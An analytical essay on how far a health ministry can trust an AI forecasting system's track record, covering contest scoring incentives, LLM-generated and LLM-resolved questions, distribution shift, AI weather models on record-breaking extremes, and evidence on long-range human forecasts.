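Most forecasting contests reward rank, which gives forecasters a reason to take risks that lower their expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for one prize on a single event. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes and reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that in contests between two forecasters, those who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

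Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, described doing something similar. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. Five skilled forecasters each took one gamble, moving their forecast on the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. On a true coin-flip, this doubles the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.5, where lower is better, but half the time it gives a perfect score on the question that worsens everyone else's score most. Over 10,000 runs, the gamblers had the best chance of a place in the top five. The honest skilled forecasters had the worst chance of the four groups, lower even than the unskilled forecasters.

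Asking more questions reduces the incentive to distort answers. In another of their simulations, with five questions that ask for a number, a perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when it answered honestly and 17.3% when it distorted two answers. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer gained much less. But ten questions that share a cause reduce the incentive no more than one or two questions would, so a forecaster can still gamble by taking the same extreme position on all of them.

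All of this can happen without the forecaster scheming. In a short contest, the bots that happen to be overconfident in the right direction get the top scores, so a ministry that adopts the winner may well be choosing an overconfident system.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which every forecaster starts with an equal chance, and a good score relative to the others raises it. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if she honestly says 80%, and 49.4% if she says 95%. The lottery gives her a reason to be honest, but it awards the prize almost at random. Among ten forecasters, even the best can have no more than a 20% chance. A second version holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most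 lotteries. With enough events, it almost always finds the best forecaster, provided that the events are independent.

### Taking the choice away

The simplest remedy is for someone else to set the questions. In its tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus published a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it two hours later. It gave the Pros a random sample of the same questions. Some bots still missed questions when a provider's service went down, but they had little opportunity to choose which ones to answer.

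Having the organizer choose the questions doesn't make the choice neutral. In that tournament, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a bot that always answered 20% would have earned a Brier score of 0.16 on them, matching the truthful forecaster's score in the imaginary city. An organizer that also sells forecasts has a reason to ask questions that look harder than they are.

When forecasters choose their questions, the organizer can require them to answer a minimum share, which helps more the higher the minimum is. If half the available questions are coin-flips and half are events with a 95% chance, a perfect forecaster who answers them all scores 0.149. With a 75% minimum, she can drop half of the coin-flips and score 0.115. That improvement of 0.034 is eleven times GPT-5's lead over the market in Prophet Arena.

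Sempere and Lawsen suggest either requiring an answer to every question or filling the gaps with the crowd's median forecast. Filling the gaps stops forecasters from gaining by skipping hard questions, but most of the scored forecasts may then be the crowd's. A system that answered one question in ten would score close to the crowd, and that score would be weak evidence of its own skill.

The number of questions a forecaster answers can be a sign of skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and built a model that uses this to help estimate ability. They studied people, who need time to answer each question. A bot can answer every question overnight, so the number it answers is weak evidence of its skill.

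### Scoring against peers

Metaculus tries to reward both accuracy and coverage. Its *Scores FAQ* describes the method it has used for tournaments since March 2024. A forecaster's Peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between her log score and each other forecaster's. If three people gave 80%, 50% and 40% to what happened, they score about +58, −12 and −46, which add up to zero. A skipped question counts as 0, the same as the average result of those who answered. Metaculus ranks forecasters by the sum of their scores, not the average, so anyone who expects to beat the others lowers her expected total by skipping a question. Difficulty gives her no reason to skip, because a hard question is hard for the others too.

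Ranking forecasters by total score instead of average score makes a large difference in practice. In the same 2025 tournament, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 22nd and 24th because they had answered too few questions. Metaculus said they might have been lucky on the questions they chose.

But summing relative scores rewards copying again. If one person says 20% and another says 60%, their average forecast is 40%. When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while someone who copied the 40% scores 0.36. When it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier beats their average score by 0.04 either way, without knowing anything about the question. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this holds in general, so under a summed relative score, an ignorant forecaster should always enter the crowd's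 average rather than skip the question.

On the main Metaculus site, the crowd's combined forecast averages 12.9 Peer points per question. Someone who copied it for as long as each of 300 questions was open would collect about 3,900 points, more than a brilliant forecaster who earned 40 points on each of 90 questions. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions, but forecasters can still look up the prices of similar questions on Polymarket.

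Peer scores also depend on who the peers are. A mediocre system looks excellent when scored against weak bots, and its developer could enter those bots. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and has them make bad forecasts on the questions she answers, which raises her relative score without making her own forecasts any better.

The prize formula adds another distortion by rewarding risk. Metaculus makes each forecaster's share of the money proportional to the square of her total score, to encourage people to answer every question early. A forecaster certain to score 100 has a squared total of 10,000, while one with even chances of scoring 0 or 200 has an expected squared total of 20,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because independent gambles largely cancel out. It also gives less weight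 to closely related questions.

Metaculus runs a separate leaderboard, Peer Accuracy, that averages the scores instead, to recognize people who research a few questions deeply. Forecasters on that leaderboard again have a reason to be selective.

### Registration and difficulty ratings

If developers must register forecasts before the outcome, nobody can invent or edit them afterwards. Registering forecasts would not expose the developer with 32 accounts, because the winning account's five forecasts are genuine and were all made on time. To rule that out, the developer would have to register every account, the full list of questions and the version of the system that will answer them, all in advance. Metaculus allowed developers to change their bots during the 2025 tournament, so some of those records combine forecasts from several successive systems.

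Ratings that adjust for difficulty are meant to make records on different questions comparable. They estimate how hard each question was from how other forecasters did on it, and give more credit for the hard ones. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a simple version, subtracting the market's score. The adjustment works when a forecaster picks questions that are easy for everybody, but not when she picks questions that are easier for her than for others. A system with unusually good data on shipping could answer only shipping questions, which most forecasters find hard, and earn a high rating that would not show how well it predicts influenza.

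The adjustment is also unreliable for rare events, because the estimate of difficulty depends partly on the outcome. If everyone gives a pandemic a 1% chance, the question looks easy if no pandemic occurs and extremely hard if one does.

### When an AI system writes and resolves the questions

Developers could reduce the room for choice by asking about almost everything, if questions were easy enough to produce. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that uses language models for most of the work of writing and resolving questions. The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly recent news articles plus a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500 share index. AI agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions from these texts, and others rejected any that were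 trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. One asked whether the United States would record at least 2,000 measles cases that year.

Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each outcome, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided the 131 cases in which they disagreed. About 71% resolved No. An expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four mistakes: one wrong Yes, one wrong No, and two questions that the system should have annulled because the required data didn't exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The expert took 13 minutes per question, so checking the whole set by hand would take more than 300 hours.

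Resolving a few percent of questions wrongly hardly affects a comparison between two forecasters on ordinary questions, but it is a serious problem for rare events. One false Yes in a hundred questions, about seventy of which were really No, is a very rough basis for an estimate. But at that rate, events with a true chance of 0.1% would appear to happen 1.5% of the time, and an accurate system would appear to understate the risk fifteenfold. A track record cannot support probabilities much smaller than the error rate of whoever resolves the questions.

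The errors may not be random, either. Working on their own, the Gemini agents annulled no questions and tended to accept search snippets at face value. When a search turned up no trace of an obscure event, such as an addition to a sanctions list, they tended to conclude that it hadn't happened. Gemini 3 Pro was the best forecaster in the test, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. A forecaster that makes the same mistakes as its resolver can get credit for a wrong forecast. The checked sample had only two wrong answers, so this probably explains little of Gemini's lead, but using a resolver from a different family of models would remove the doubt.

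The questions also follow patterns that a forecaster can learn. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan and the question asked whether it would act within three months, the answer was almost always No. A system that learned this would score well on the next batch of questions from the same generator. Some of what it learned would be true of the world, since institutions are slow, and some would reflect which announcements the generator turns into questions.

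### The questions that will matter

An honest organizer could set thousands of questions, require an answer to each, hide the crowd's forecasts and hire people to check the outcomes. The record would then be a fair sample of the questions the organizer asks.

Bosse and colleagues want questions that, among other things, resolve within a reasonable time and have a probability that isn't close to 0% or 100%. They list relevance to a decision as a secondary quality. These requirements are sensible for telling forecasters apart, but they steer the set away from questions like the ministry's, about a rare event where the answer matters a great deal. Bosse and colleagues also want the whole set to represent real forecasting tasks, but drawing a representative sample requires knowing what the tasks will be. Nobody can draw at random from the questions a health ministry will face in 2030, because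 the strains, policies and rival governments that will prompt them may not exist yet.

The ministry can get a more representative track record by asking the system every question it has to decide from now on and keeping all the answers. Nobody would then be choosing questions because they are easy or would make a good headline. But at twenty such decisions a year, collecting 300 forecasts will take fifteen years, and by then the system that made the first ones will be long out of use.

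## Whether accuracy carries over to new kinds of question

Until the system has a long record on the ministry's own decisions, the ministry has to rely on how it did on questions that other people chose. That is reasonable only if the fourth premise holds and the system's skill extends to the new question. The skill may not extend if the ministry asks a different mix of questions from those in the record, or if the world has changed and familiar questions now have different answers.

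### A different mix and a different world

Suppose a system earns a Brier score of 0.10 on routine questions and 0.30 on questions about crises. If routine questions make up 90% of its record, its overall score is 0.12, which looks excellent. If half of the ministry's questions are about crises, the system will score 0.20 overall. The score is worse only because the ministry asks more crisis questions, which the system always handled badly. On those questions, the ministry would do better to assume 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

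A track record can also mislead because the world has changed. Suppose one in five outbreaks of some animal disease has reached people, and the system gives each new outbreak a 20% chance of doing so. Its expected score is 0.16. Then the virus mutates, and half of the outbreaks reach people. If the system stays at 20%, its expected score worsens to 0.34, although the questions look the same as before. Splitting the record by topic would not reveal the problem, because everything in the record happened before the mutation.

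Google Flu Trends, a service Google has since closed, shows how easily a method's accuracy can fail to carry over to new conditions. It estimated how many people had flu from Google searches, so it relied on a stable link between being ill and searching. If one in ten people with flu looks up the symptoms and hardly anyone else does, 1,000 searches point to 10,000 cases. If a television report about a frightening new strain then prompts 1,000 healthy people to search as well, the same rule gives 20,000 cases, although nobody else has fallen ill. Such reports are most likely when a new strain appears, which is also when a health ministry most needs the estimate.

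### Reweighting the record

If only the mix of cases has changed, the standard statistical remedy is to reweight the data. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, give the example of data from a single hospital, which are cheap to collect but may not represent patients across the United States. Analysts can weight each patient by how common such patients are nationally relative to the hospital.

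The ministry can do the same with past forecasts by giving each question a weight equal to its kind's share of the new mix divided by that kind's share of the record. If the record is 90% routine questions and the new mix is half routine and half crisis, routine questions get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and crisis questions get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The reweighted score is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.30 = 0.20, which estimates how the system will do on the new mix before any new outcomes are known.

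But the reweighted record is less informative than the original. A common way to measure the loss is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares, which gives the number of equally weighted questions that would be about as informative. For a record of 300 questions, that number is 108 if thirty are about crises and 12 if only three are. If none are, the weight for a crisis question is 0.5 divided by zero, so the record can't be reweighted, however many routine questions it contains.

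In practice the calculation may fail less visibly. Analysts usually estimate the weights with a regression that predicts, from a case's features, whether it belongs to the old data or the new, so reweighting corrects only for differences recorded in those features. If the ministry files its bird flu question under "health", along with questions about hospital waiting times, the regression will return an ordinary weight.

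### Correcting a forecaster group by group

Reweighting also takes a new calculation for every new mix. A developer can instead correct a forecaster in advance, so that its probabilities stay calibrated across many mixes. The method comes from research on fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) worry about a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The forecasts can be calibrated for the community as a whole and still be too low for the members who could easily repay.

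Their remedy, multicalibration, requires the forecasts to be calibrated, to within a chosen margin, in every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, and the list might include every group defined by a combination of four features.

Suppose a system gave 200 events a 10% chance each and twenty of them happened. Those forecasts are calibrated overall, but half were about trade disputes, of which two happened, and half were about disease outbreaks, of which eighteen happened. If the developer lowers the trade forecasts to 2% and raises the outbreak forecasts to 18%, the Brier score improves from 0.090 to 0.084. In general, shifting a group's forecasts by their average error lowers the group's average squared error by the square of the shift. Correcting one group can make the forecasts for an overlapping group less calibrated, so the developer has to keep rechecking the groups. The process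 eventually ends if the developer corrects only large groups whose average error exceeds a set margin, because each correction then reduces the total error by at least a minimum amount, and the total can't fall below zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected forecaster is never less accurate than the original.

Kim and colleagues found that this also protects against changes in the mix. Their list contains weighting functions instead of groups, and for each function, the average over the record of weight × (outcome − forecast) must be close to zero. If one of these functions turns the record into the ministry's mix, the average forecast in that mix nearly equals the average outcome, even if the developer had never heard of the ministry. In the example, if nine-tenths of the new questions are about outbreaks, 16.4% of the events will happen. The original system would still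 forecast 10% for each, while the corrected system's forecasts would average 16.4%.

Kim and colleagues prove that such a forecaster does nearly as well on any new mix as an analyst who reweights the record for it. They assume that the same features go with the same chance of the event in the old data and the new, so the proof does not cover the mutated virus. Matching the analyst is also of little use where reweighting fails because the record holds no similar question. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues likewise guarantee calibration only for groups that make up a large enough share of the data and that someone could have recognized beforehand.

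The guarantee also applies only to averages. If the system gives ten new strains a 10% chance each and one of them spreads, its average forecast is exactly right, but that is of little help to a ministry that must decide about one strain.

### Which likeness counts

All of these methods need someone to sort the questions into kinds first. The ministry could class its question as being about disease, viruses that jump from animals to people, or something dramatic happening within a year. Suppose that 4% of all the events the system put at about 4% happened, but 7% of those about disease did, and one in nine of those about animal viruses. Each narrower class contains cases more like the ministry's own but fewer of them, and the narrowest, this strain in this year, contains none.

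Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually trace it to Hans Reichenbach in 1949. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that it affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions. He separates two questions. The first is which class gives the event's real probability. He thinks this question rests on a mistake, because a probability is always conditional on something. For example, the chance of spread given that the virus comes from animals differs from the chance given that it has already infected a farm worker, and neither is simply the chance of spread. The second question is which of these probabilities a person should rely on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

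More data does not fully settle which class to use. Ideally the ministry would use a class so uniform that dividing it further would never change the frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find such a class, or even confirm that they have found one, with finite data and computation, because there are too many ways to divide it.

Every question differs from earlier ones in some ways, if only in its date, and resembles them in others. Anyone who says a question is outside a system's range has to explain why the particular difference should affect the answer. Weather forecasting provides some evidence about which differences matter, because researchers can control what data an AI model is trained on.

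### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained three sets of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained the first set on all the data. For the second, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for the third set they removed a quarter at random but left the strong storms in. They then tested all the models on the twenty Category 5 (strongest) cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

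The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on ordinary global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of storms, but they failed to predict the intensity of the Category 5 storms. Their forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals, although these storms fall below 970. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm already stronger than anything in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They predicted a moderate Category 3 storm for Hurricane Lee in 2023, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable. The models trained with a random quarter of the data removed did fairly well, so the failure came from the missing strong cyclones and not from the smaller amount of data.

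These models' records on everyday weather did not show which of them would miss a Category 5 hurricane, so the fourth premise failed in this controlled experiment.

Two further results suggest that what models learn can carry over between oceans, where tropical cyclones work the same way, but not between storms that merely have the same low pressure. The models trained without strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of pressures below 988 hectopascals in their training data, from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, the models did much better on Pacific storms than models trained without any strong cyclones, and on three of thirteen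 storms they matched the fully trained version.

The experiment covered one model and one kind of event, and Sun and colleagues only speculate that other models would behave similarly. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader comparison. It covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind was more extreme than anything at that place in the same calendar month since 1979. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared leading AI models with HRES, a European model that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all the weather of 2020, but HRES beat all of them on the record-breaking cases at nearly every forecast length.

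The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. The models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed the errors. The sample is smaller than it looks, because a single heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighboring places, but the same pattern appeared in both years.

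Zhang and colleagues guarded against a mistake that the ministry could also make. If forecasters are tested only on disasters that happened, whoever gives the highest probabilities gets the best score. A system that gave every outbreak a 99% chance of becoming a pandemic would score very well on a list of past pandemics. So they also compared the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and HRES was still the most accurate.

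AI weather models have improved since the ones Zhang and colleagues tested. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated newer models that produce many possible futures instead of a single forecast. The best of them, FGN, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the leading physics-based system did for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. Its advantage over that system was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, contrary to what a skeptic would expect. But it still underestimated peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts was not well calibrated.

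These results are compatible with Sun's. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are present every day and in every year of the training data, whereas its peak strength depends on processes that show up fully only in rare storms. However, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A system can therefore predict one aspect of a new event well and another badly. The ministry's system might be good at judging whether a strain will reach another country's farms but poor at judging whether it will spread between people.

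### From storms to world events

A language model has been trained on accounts of the 1918 flu and later pandemics, so it is more like the weather models trained on strong cyclones in another ocean than those trained without any. That comparison holds only if the new strain spreads by the same biological steps as earlier ones, and the system's score on football and elections gives no information about that. When weather forecasters distrust the AI, they can also fall back on a physics-based model such as HRES, but there may be no equivalent for a treaty or a new virus.

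AI accuracy in forecasting world events does seem to depend on the subject. In July 2026 Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, judged that the best bots were very slightly better than the best human forecasters on finance and very slightly worse on everything else. Preseen's bot had just beaten every human in a Metaculus finance tournament. Alexander suspects that bots do well in finance because it is self-contained and full of data. Accuracy also falls as the world changes after the training period. Zhang and colleagues note that AI weather models tend to do worse the further the test year is from their training years. AI forecasters of world events can partly make up for this by searching the news, but recent news is less useful if the way things work has changed.

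A ministry could check whether a system's accuracy has carried over to new subjects before. If a developer tuned the system on some subjects and then tested it on one kept out of the tuning, that would be one trial of whether the skill transfers, however many questions the test contained. Twenty successes in twenty such trials would show, with 95% confidence, only that the skill fails on fewer than 14% of subjects. Applying that figure to the bird flu question also assumes that the question is a random draw from the same pool of subjects, but the ministry is asking it because it is unusual.

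### The treaty forecast

Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He was dismayed, because the movement he belongs to had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He set the forecasts aside because he thought the question was outside the range of things AI forecasters are probably good at.

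This argument has some merit. No two countries have ever signed a treaty like it, and AI forecasters have earned their reputation on elections, wars and prices. Alexander adds that experts on AI, including many safety advocates, have in the past predicted its progress better than superforecasters did. His essay also contains a small example that he could not have recognized at the time. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup, and a bot later won. Events given a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so the forecast was not much of a mistake, but the result favors a forecast of 50% over one of 15% by about three to one.

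But the case depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The treaty can be classed as a question about the future of AI, a field where ordinary forecasters have done poorly. It can also be classed as a question about whether two rival powers will sign a demanding agreement, which is close to what superforecasters do best and where skepticism is usually right.

Alexander was also inconsistent. Earlier in the same essay he asked both systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, and the agreement impressed him. That question was also about something unprecedented, and it will take longer to settle than most, but he called a question out of range only when the answer was unwelcome. He admits that rejecting the first forecasts that challenged his worldview is "a bad look".

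Even a sound objection doesn't justify returning to one's original view. Suppose someone would have given the treaty a 20% chance unaided, and thinks there is an even chance that the AI forecasters' skill extends to such questions. The two AI forecasts average 1.6%, so a sensible compromise is halfway between that and 20%, or about 11%. To stay near 20%, they would have to be almost certain that the skill does not carry over.

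The strongest reply to Alexander is that human experts also lack a track record on new kinds of question. No epidemiologist has a record on this strain, and no diplomat has one on treaties for inspecting data centers. Short-term success does not settle which people to trust either. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere observes that his own group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a study of existential risk, though both groups include people who are good at short-term questions. He also warns against abandoning forecasts for methods such as scenario planning, which may rest on even stronger assumptions about the future and may give no sign when all of those assumptions are wrong.

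Human experts can still have an advantage if they understand the mechanism, which a physics-based weather model also represents in a limited sense. An epidemiologist who knows which mutations let a virus bind to cells in the human airway has a reason for her estimate that does not depend on how often similar strains have spread. If an AI system offers the same reasoning, the ministry can assess it in the same way, but the ministry is then relying on the argument rather than on the system's track record.

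The ministry can avoid Alexander's mistake by deciding how far it trusts the system on this kind of question before it asks. Suppose it sees an even chance that the skill carries over, and its own estimate from earlier strains is 10%. A forecast of 4% would then move its estimate to 7%, and a forecast of 40% would move it to 25%. If it would have accepted the 40% in full but discounted the 4%, it doubts the answer rather than the system's ability to handle this kind of question.

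## What short-term accuracy says about forecasts decades ahead

Suppose the ministry is considering a vaccine factory that would run for 25 years, and its AI system puts the chance of a flu pandemic at 2% in any one year. If that chance never changes and the years are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic during the factory's life is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 40%. If the true figure is 1% a year, the 25-year chance is 22%, and if it is 3%, the 25-year chance is 53%. An error of one percentage point would be hard to detect in a record of one-year forecasts, but it moves the 25-year forecast by 14 to 17 points.

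The yearly chance of an event may also change, and a system that forecasts well a few months ahead may not foresee the change. AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record over decades, and the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously. The best evidence on whether short-term accuracy lasts comes from human forecasters.

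### The first 300 days

Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, in which the top performers each year joined elite teams of superforecasters. They report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, although some of them should have slipped back if luck had put them at the top. According to Hindustan Times, they also found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. (AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a book on the same research that gives 100 days for the ordinary forecasters.)

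Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a white paper for Good Judgment, compared the company's superforecasters with members of the public who used its open site. He used 108 questions put to both groups and compared only forecasts made on the same question on the same day. The superforecasters' average error was 0.166 and the public's was 0.259, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. At every point up to 300 days before a question resolved, the superforecasters' average error was smaller than the public's was 30 days before.

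Good Judgment sells these forecasts, so it had an interest in the result. The 300-day figure comes only from questions that stayed open that long, while the average question was open for 214 days. If the longest questions were easier, perhaps because more of them were about unlikely changes, accuracy would seem to fall more slowly with time than it does.

Even if we accept these results, they only cover forecasts less than a year ahead. In a 2015 passage that Sempere quotes, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped run the research on superforecasters, wrote that nobody had shown any ability to predict anything beyond the obvious about geopolitics or economics ten years ahead. He added that the accuracy of the experts in his own earlier research had declined toward chance by five years ahead.

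### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked another 34 people the same question and also whether particular countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last of these questions became fully resolvable in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts.

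The researchers chose subjects that change slowly but do change, to give forecasters a fair chance. They left out countries such as Iceland, which nobody expects to build nuclear weapons. After 25 years, 12% of the 42 nuclear cases and 23% of the 40 border cases had changed, counting both years together. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists, and compared both groups with a constant forecast of the base rate, which is known only in hindsight. The table gives Brier scores.

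| Subject and years ahead | Cases that changed | Constant forecast | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On borders, both groups beat the constant forecast, but the specialists did no better than the generalists. On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better, mostly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance of a country going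 nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

The statistical tests make the specialists' lead look firmer than it is. A little over half of their lead at 25 years comes from their higher forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea. India tested bombs in 1998 and Pakistan followed within the year, so those two cases largely share a cause. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

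Tetlock and colleagues think the specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that moves borders. The epidemiologist would have a similar advantage if she knew which mutations let a virus spread. This suggests that long-range skill depends on the subject. The nuclear specialists were already slightly ahead at five years and the border specialists were not, so on each subject the five-year comparison correctly indicated whether specialists would be ahead at 25 years. That gives the fourth premise some support, but from only two subjects.

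### Extending the curve to a century

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. On the extended curve, border forecasters do no better than someone who always answers 50% just after fifty years, while nuclear specialists still do better after a hundred. But always answering 50% is a very weak baseline for events this uncommon, and even the constant forecast easily beats it on the 25-year border questions. The curve also assumes that errors keep growing in the same way for three or four times as long as anyone has measured.

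The 1997 group also forecast the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, and the generalists gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But for the next 50 and 100 years, both groups gave about 30% and 40%, so a ministry estimating the risk by 2097 would gain almost nothing by choosing the group with the better record.

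The specialists' lead on this question is also fragile. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on average and the generalists 0.73.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-term accuracy with views about the distant future began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation over about four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Some questions covered the next few years, and others covered threats to humanity by 2100. The superforecasters and the experts disagreed widely about this century's risks, and the Institute hoped that the short-term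 questions would eventually show which group to believe.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results so far, reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck.

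Despite that near-tie, the two groups' accuracy differed widely between subjects. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 21% to 44% chance, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%. If those four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they are closer to a single surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, and counted that way they favor the experts' view by only about 3 to 1.

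On climate technology, the superforecasters were less wrong than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on the first but less accurate on the second. Neither result shows how much change to expect by 2100.

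The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held particular views about existential risk, and found correlations close to zero. The study could have missed a real link, because with 169 people a correlation would have to be above about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and luck on only 38 questions would make any real correlation look smaller. But the result does show that when two groups have equal records over three years and disagree about the end of the century, those records currently give a ministry no reason to prefer either view. Likewise, if an AI system matches superforecasters on questions about the next few months, that gives no reason to prefer its forecasts for the end of the century.

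Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which suits such rules. When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. AI developers could register forecasts on the same questions now, though these would cover a shorter period than the human ones.

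### Learning from forecasts of a year or less

Waiting for such results takes too long for most decisions, so Lukas Finnveden suggests a way to build up to long-range forecasts in steps, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). (Forethought is a research organization.)

The first step uses forecasts of the next day's news. AI systems write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, other systems answer them, and a third set reads the paper and scores the answers. This produces enough data to train a forecaster directly, and the forecaster can pick up rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

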